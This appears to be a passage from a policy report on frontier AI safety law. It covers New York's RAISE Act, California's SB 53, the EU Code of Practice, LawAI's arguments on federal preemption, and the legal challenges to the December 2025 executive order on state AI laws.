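The June bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Its penalties were much higher than California's. The attorney general could have sought up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones, according to Willkie (2025), another law firm. The bill also covered some models distilled from a frontier model, if the compute cost more than $5 million.

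IAPP reported that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature pass the amendments she had negotiated. The amendments followed in March 2026 and were meant to bring the act closer to California's law, according to the Wikipedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the RAISE Act text agreed at signing. That text has the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53, applies only to models with some connection to New York, and exempts universities' academic research. Its scope otherwise matches California's, so the separate rule for distilled models seems to have been dropped.

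The main duties are now close to California's too. Large developers must publish and follow a safety plan, review it every year and explain changes within 30 days. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, a statement from the act's sponsor, emphasises that New York, unlike California, is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services, paid for by fees on developers, to enforce the act and issue rules. This office is closer than anything in SB 53 to the well-resourced public body that Arnold and Bernardo wanted, although its power to issue rules may not let it change which models the act covers.

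The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that RAISE "harmonizes directly" with SB 53 and so does not add to a patchwork of state laws. That weakens the case for urgent preemption of frontier safety laws, at least while other states copy the same model. The argument does not cover the patchwork that state laws on other subjects, such as algorithmic discrimination and child safety, may create.

### Too weak or too burdensome?

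LawAI's published view of SB 53 is favourable but indirect. In November 2025 Bullock listed incident reporting, whistleblower protection and transparency rules among "light-touch" measures that Congress might adopt, and thought none of them would significantly burden innovation. He named SB 53's transparency and whistleblower sections as the state rules that a matching federal law could preempt. He thus supported this type of rule but did not assess how well California had drafted its version. LawAI appears to have published no assessment of the RAISE Act.

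Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) is more critical. It scores SB 53 against ten governance principles, finds only partial or vague alignment, and calls the law "foundational but limited". The score depends heavily on the choice of principles. The analysis also raises the more basic question of whether a law built on disclosure can adequately address catastrophic risk. Weil and Arnold argued in April that transparency is mostly preparation for other measures.

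Free-market critics are split. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* calls SB 53 a better first step than the "heavy-handed" SB 1047, provided that California keeps its definition of "frontier" up to date. Before Hochul signed RAISE, the Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the bill gave too much authority to the attorney general and state agencies. These two positions are hard to reconcile, because someone has to update the definition. Arnold and Bernardo's purpose clause is one way to let an agency do that without giving it unlimited discretion.

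Industry opposition to RAISE was blunter. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reports that the industry group AIN spent at least $57,000 on Facebook ads between June and early August 2025. Some portrayed the bill as bad for start-ups, while ads on X warned that overregulation "could wipe out thousands of New York Tech jobs". The claim about start-ups fits the final law poorly, because the main duties apply only to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and earn over $500 million a year.

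### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act had already set binding rules for general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with them. The European AI Office, which oversees these models, published the Code on 10 July 2025. Independent experts wrote it, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025), and it has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

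The chapters on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53 of the Act, which covers providers of general-purpose models broadly. The safety and security chapter corresponds to Article 55 and applies only to models with "systemic risk". Providers of these models must test them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and must assess and mitigate risks at EU level, according to the text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*.

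The Act initially identifies these models by a training threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in SB 53. The Code's drafters expected the chapter to apply to between 5 and 15 providers, while the threshold would have covered about 33 models, according to the think tank interface. These figures are not directly comparable, since one provider can have several models. Interface was concerned that the threshold reaches beyond the most advanced models, and Arnold and Bernardo had warned California about the same kind of over-inclusion.

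Signing the Code gives a company a recognised way to demonstrate compliance with the Act, but the Code's objectives state that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) explains that a company that refuses to sign is still bound by the Act but can show in another way that it complies. Article 56 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires the AI Office and a board of member states to assess whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. The European Commission can then approve the code and give it general validity across the EU.

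Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic had committed to signing the code by 30 July 2025, while Meta refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, a web page on the drafting process. The obligations themselves took effect on 2 August 2025. According to the law firm BCLP, the AI Office was to work closely with providers, especially signatories, for the first year, which has now ended, and full enforcement was set for 2 August 2026.

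LawAI itself seems to have said little publicly about the Code in 2025. In *Christoph Winter's remarks to the European Parliament on AI Agents and Democracy*, given a week after the Code's publication, Winter (2025) told a committee that AI agents should refuse actions that would be illegal for a human in the same position. Winter, who had advised on the Code, noted that it already treats "lawlessness" as a model tendency that can contribute to systemic risk. But nobody yet had a reliable way to measure it.

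Winter's other concern was staffing. If a company claims that its agent follows the law, the AI Office needs people who can test the claim independently. Winter said the Office's budget was smaller than the €190 million pay package Meta had reportedly offered a single AI researcher, though this comparison does not show how many people the Office needs.

In April 2026 LawAI launched the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law with the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. LawAI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) describes it as the first scholarly commentary devoted only to the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The commentary begins with Chapter V, which includes the articles behind the Code. Winter, its general editor, said many of the most important provisions have more than one reasonable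 interpretation. The contributors therefore set out the strongest arguments on each side and say when they favour one. The announcement takes no position on the Code itself.

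## LawAI on how to preempt state law and on the December executive order

LawAI's criticism of the moratorium left open what a good preemption law would look like. Bullock gave an answer in *AI Federalism*, which the legal website Lawfare published on 24 November 2025, four days after Republicans began trying to add preemption to the defence bill. He argues that Congress and the states should divide authority over AI gradually, over years, and that Congress should displace only fairly narrow kinds of state law, and only after working out its own policy.

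### The lesson from electricity and airlines

Bullock's evidence is mainly historical. He claims that the United States has never settled who regulates an important new technology in any other way, and electricity is his fullest example. American homes first had electric power in the 1880s, when it had to come from a plant within a few miles, and cities did most of the regulating. Alternating current later let utilities send power much further. States became the main regulators from 1907, but courts struck down their rules on sales across state lines. Congress responded in 1935 with the Federal Power Act, which put interstate transmission and wholesale sales under a federal commission and left retail sales to the states.

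Nobody could have drawn that line in 1890, when there was hardly any interstate trade in electricity. Bullock writes that if Congress had instead imposed an early ban like the AI moratorium, federal officials would have had to license electricians and decide which towns should bury their power lines.

The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 also came only after decades of experience with air travel. Bullock adds the example of airport noise, which is both a local nuisance and a matter of interstate commerce. Courts, Congress, local governments and federal agencies worked out who should control it after jet engines and busy modern airports had made it a serious problem.

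Congress has always worked this way, but that does not prove that it should. Bullock's better argument is that nobody can foresee which risks a young technology will create, so nobody can sensibly assign them to one level of government in advance. A ban on state laws also stops Congress from learning which of those laws work. Bullock's case is weakest on speed, because electricity took about fifty years to reach the settlement of 1935, and a supporter of preemption could reply that AI is developing much too fast for that.

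Bullock concedes that a polarised Congress may find it harder than its predecessors did to pass one narrow preemption law after another, and that some misguided state laws may take effect in the meantime. He thinks such laws would strengthen the case for preempting them. Colorado's AI Act, a 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination, had already generated a good deal of support for broad preemption before it took effect.

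The free-market R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* rejects the comparison with older technologies, arguing that AI involves interstate commerce and speech much more than the technologies of the agrarian and industrial ages did. This is a fair point against the electricity example. A town can bury its power lines without affecting the next state, but a developer trains a model once and releases it everywhere, so one state's rule on training can affect users in all fifty. The point is weaker against the airline example, because air travel also crosses state lines. It also doesn't explain how Congress would know in advance which state rules to remove.

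### Bullock's four recommendations

Bullock first recommends that preemption should reach only as far as the accompanying federal policy. A federal law that matched SB 53's rules for frontier developers, for example, would not justify preempting state laws on self-driving cars. A more comprehensive federal regime could justify broader preemption. Federal law stops states from setting different requirements for medical devices, for instance, but it also regulates those devices in great detail.

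Bullock also wants Congress to target narrow, well-understood categories of state law. His model is the policy writer Dean Ball's proposal for a federal transparency regime slightly stronger than the states'. In exchange, Congress would preempt state laws on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure mandates and "mental health". Bullock thinks the last category is far too broad and should cover only AI used for therapy or mental health treatment.

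His third recommendation is that if Congress wants neither itself nor the states to regulate something, as it did with air fares, it should make that decision deliberately and for a well-defined area. Most supporters of the moratorium did not defend it as deregulation, but said a federal framework would follow. Bullock thinks a ban makes a framework less likely, because preemption is what the framework's supporters have to offer in return for federal rules.

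Finally, preemption should leave room for Congress to change its mind. Ball proposed a three-year limit. Three years before Bullock wrote the essay, OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT, and he suggests that two years might be better.

Ball's proposal fits the first recommendation less well than Bullock implies. The new federal rules would cover transparency, but most of the laws states would lose concern other subjects, such as pricing and discrimination. Bullock could defend preempting those laws as deliberate deregulation, but he does not. He says he is not judging whether the trade would be good policy.

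### The leaked draft and the signed order

While Congress was considering preemption, the White House prepared to act alone. A draft executive order leaked on 19 November, and President Trump signed the final version on 11 December. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, found the two nearly identical in substance. Under the signed order:

- The attorney general sets up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court.
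- The Commerce Department publishes a list of "onerous" state AI laws.
- Commerce and other agencies look for federal grants they can withhold from states with such laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) considers a federal disclosure standard for AI that would override conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains how the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts some state AI laws.
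- Two White House officials draft a preemption bill for Congress.

The biggest changes were in the statement of purpose. The draft had criticised Colorado's AI Act and SB 53, and dismissed catastrophic risk from AI as a "purely speculative suspicion". The final order still criticised Colorado but left out SB 53 and the remark about risk. Bullock thought this made it "merely probable", rather than "virtually certain", that the administration would target SB 53.

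The final order also bars the White House's bill from proposing to preempt state child safety laws, but that exception does not apply to the lawsuits or the grants. Bullock saw the exception mainly as a sign of the administration's preferences, and noted that states could rewrite many of the laws the White House dislikes as child safety laws.

### The commerce clause

From Congress's constitutional power over interstate commerce, courts have derived the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine that limits state laws that discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it excessively, even where Congress has not legislated. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made the best-known case for using it against state AI laws. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, written for the firm, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argued that Congress should govern the national AI market while states police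 harmful uses within their borders. In their view, the doctrine means that states cannot pass sweeping AI laws just because Congress has not acted. The firm acknowledges in its primer, *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, that the doctrine "leaves significant room for states to regulate".

Bullock relies mainly on *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) to rebut the commerce clause argument. In that case, the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in tight confinement. He reads the majority opinion as holding that a state law is generally safe unless it deliberately favours the state's own businesses. Even those who make the commerce clause argument usually admit that the AI laws they dislike do not do that.

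They rely instead on *Pike v. Bruce Church, Inc.* (1970), which lets a court strike down a law that treats everyone alike if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. In that case, Arizona had required growers to pack Arizona cantaloupes inside the state, and the only local benefit was to the growers' trade. The Court stressed that this was not a safety law.

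*Pike* is still good law. In *Ross*, Justice Kavanaugh counted six justices who would keep its balancing test, so Bullock could not rely on *Ross* alone. He also argues that frontier safety laws would survive *Pike*. Andreessen Horowitz's case against New York's RAISE Act depends on the claim that the act is unlikely to make people much safer. New York's legislature decided otherwise, and Bullock doubts that a federal court would overrule it on a question of policy.

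Bullock's conclusion seems sound for SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which treat developers in and outside the state alike. He did not extend it to every state AI law, and said the Task Force might well win a case somewhere. He also became more cautious, calling the argument "legally meritless" in his commentary on the leaked draft but "legally dubious" in December. Both times he promised a fuller analysis within weeks, but LawAI does not appear to have published one.

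The Justice Department announced the Task Force in January 2026, according to *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, a Harvard Law Review essay that describes the order as at odds with how the doctrine has developed. A post for the Yale Journal on Regulation pointed out that the department could have brought some of these cases without the order.

In August 2026 the Justice Department filed in support of Elon Musk's company xAI in its lawsuit against a Minnesota law, as Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. The law banned AI "nudification", the creation of realistic nude images from pictures of clothed people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the ban took effect. It argued that the ban violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, and it made no commerce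 clause claim.

On 4 September the judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited three months after the law passed before suing and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The ruling is therefore little evidence of whether the free speech argument is right, and none on the commerce clause. xAI has appealed. The case still exposes a gap in LawAI's analysis. Bullock had doubted that the Task Force would find a strong argument that others had missed, but neither of his commentaries examined the First Amendment as a way to attack state AI laws.

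### The FCC's authority

A more basic problem with the FCC theory is that Congress probably never gave the agency authority over AI. The FCC gets its powers from the Communications Act, which covers telecommunications services, and Bullock argues that AI is not one. The FCC had never before claimed significant authority over AI development.

Courts have also become more sceptical of agencies that claim new powers under old statutes. The Supreme Court no longer defers to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws, and it expects clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of major importance. Lawrence Spiwak, a strong supporter of preemption, studied the FCC's options and called the effort "a Quixotic exercise in futility". Harold Feld of the advocacy group Public Knowledge reached much the same conclusion. Spiwak's view is especially good evidence for LawAI's position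 because he would have liked the theory to work.

Bullock suggested in November that the FCC could get around the problem by designing a disclosure standard and leaving Congress to enact it. This would be lawful, but it would require a new statute, and the order was supposed to make progress without one.

### The FTC and Colorado

The FTC theory mainly targeted Colorado's 2024 law, which required developers and users of certain AI systems to take "reasonable care" to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Trump's order claimed that such a law could force models to produce false results, for example by hiding real differences between groups. Under the theory, a company that followed the law would then be deceiving its customers, which the FTC Act forbids, so the federal ban would override the state law.

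Bullock called Colorado's statute "a pretty bad law" but thought the state would probably win in court. The statute defined algorithmic discrimination as differential treatment or impact that was already unlawful, so it could require a false output only if another valid law already required it. Even a false output does not necessarily deceive anyone if the company tells its customers enough about how the system works. As far as Bullock could tell, the FTC had never used its ban on deception to preempt a state civil rights or consumer protection law. A policy statement generally cannot preempt anything by itself, though companies could cite one in court.

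Trump gave the FTC 90 days, until March 2026, to issue the statement, according to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*. The FTC published its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) in the Federal Register on 7 July, and only as a proposal. By then Colorado had repealed the 2024 law and replaced it with one due to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law*. Bullock's point about the word "unlawful" therefore concerns a text that no longer applies.

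The FTC made the new Colorado law its main example anyway. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains the reasoning. Colorado might hold a developer liable when a customer uses its product in a discriminatory way. The developer might then quietly adjust the model's outputs to protect itself, which would mislead users who expected the most accurate answer.

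But the FTC also accepts that a company can avoid deception by disclosing prominently enough what its model aims to do. This supports Bullock's argument, because if a company can adjust its model for Colorado and tell its users so, it can obey both laws and they don't directly conflict. The FTC could still argue that Colorado's law is an obstacle to the purpose of the federal one. Arnold & Porter suggests it might do so on the ground that the law may push developers into changes that are hard to disclose fully. That argument seems weaker, since a court would have to read a good deal into a general ban on deception.

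The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) objected that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, agreed with the FTC in *Public Comment re* that state laws raise free speech problems, but worried about federal regulators deciding what makes a model "accurate". The comment period ended on 31 July, and the FTC does not appear to have issued a final version since.

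### Withholding grants

Bullock thought the grant provisions were the part of the order most likely to affect state laws, and he was least sure how a court would treat them. The other theories depend on legal questions he thought he could answer, such as whether AI is a telecommunications service. But the administration can withhold a grant without showing that anything is wrong with a state's AI law, and the state then has to find a way to get the money.

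The clearest target was BEAD, the broadband program that the moratorium's sponsors had also used. In June 2025 NTIA, which runs the program, withdrew its approval for all "non-deployment" spending, meaning anything other than building networks. This affected an estimated $21 billion or more. The order threatened any state with an AI law on Commerce's list, whereas the last drafts of the moratorium threatened only states that accepted new BEAD money.

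The states would mainly argue that Congress set a formula for distributing the BEAD money and did not let NTIA withhold it for unrelated reasons. The White House claimed that AI laws were related because a patchwork of them could undermine broadband projects. Bullock found this hard to take seriously, since a transparency rule for AI companies has little effect on companies that lay cable.

States had also just won a similar case against the Department of Transportation, which had tried to make its grants conditional on help with immigration enforcement. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island ruled that the conditions exceeded the department's authority, were "arbitrary and capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act, and violated constitutional limits on federal spending conditions. Higher courts could still reverse that ruling.

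BEAD cases are harder because of two provisions in the program's statute. Section 1702(o) of Title 47 exempts NTIA's BEAD decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act. The day after the draft leaked, Bullock listed a claim under that act among the states' plausible arguments, but he left it out of his December list for BEAD. Section 1702(n) in effect lets a court overturn a BEAD decision only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. States could reply that this limit covers only lawsuits brought "under" the BEAD statute, which would exclude a claim that NTIA exceeded its powers. Courts sometimes accept that argument, but Bullock describes it as a narrow exception.

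The order also covers other grants. The federal government gives state and local governments about a trillion dollars a year, and agencies have discretion over more than a quarter of it. Bullock expected most of these grants to be safe, but whether a particular grant is safe depends on the statute behind it. The order set no deadline for agencies to finish their reviews.

A state might give in without going to court, because a lawsuit could delay its funding for years. Bullock thought smaller conservative states with large rural populations were the most exposed, while California and New York could afford to refuse. Commerce's list of "onerous" laws, on which the BEAD threat depends, was due by 11 March 2026, according to Butzel Long's *Department Of Commerce Report On State Artificial Intelligence Laws* (2026).

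States kept legislating despite the threat to their grants. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted more than 100 new AI laws across more than half the states by 1 July. But that total does not show how many bills legislators weakened or dropped to protect those grants.

### Preemption bills in Congress

Outside reconciliation, a preemption bill would need votes from both parties in the Senate, including seven Democrats by Bullock's count in November 2025. He predicted that any new moratorium would have a realistic chance only if it came with real federal AI policy, and that the most likely result was still no deal.

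The main proposals of 2026 have followed the first part of that prediction. The White House issued its legislative recommendations on 20 March (cited in Institute for Family Studies, 2026). On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft House bill (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The bill would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

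This draft is much closer to Bullock's recommendations than the moratorium was. It pairs preemption with federal rules on a related subject, does not preempt state laws that concern only the use of AI, and expires after three years. That is still longer than he preferred, and "targeting the development of AI models" could cover more than catastrophic risk. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and a safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

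By September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft with stronger federal powers. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, it would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026.
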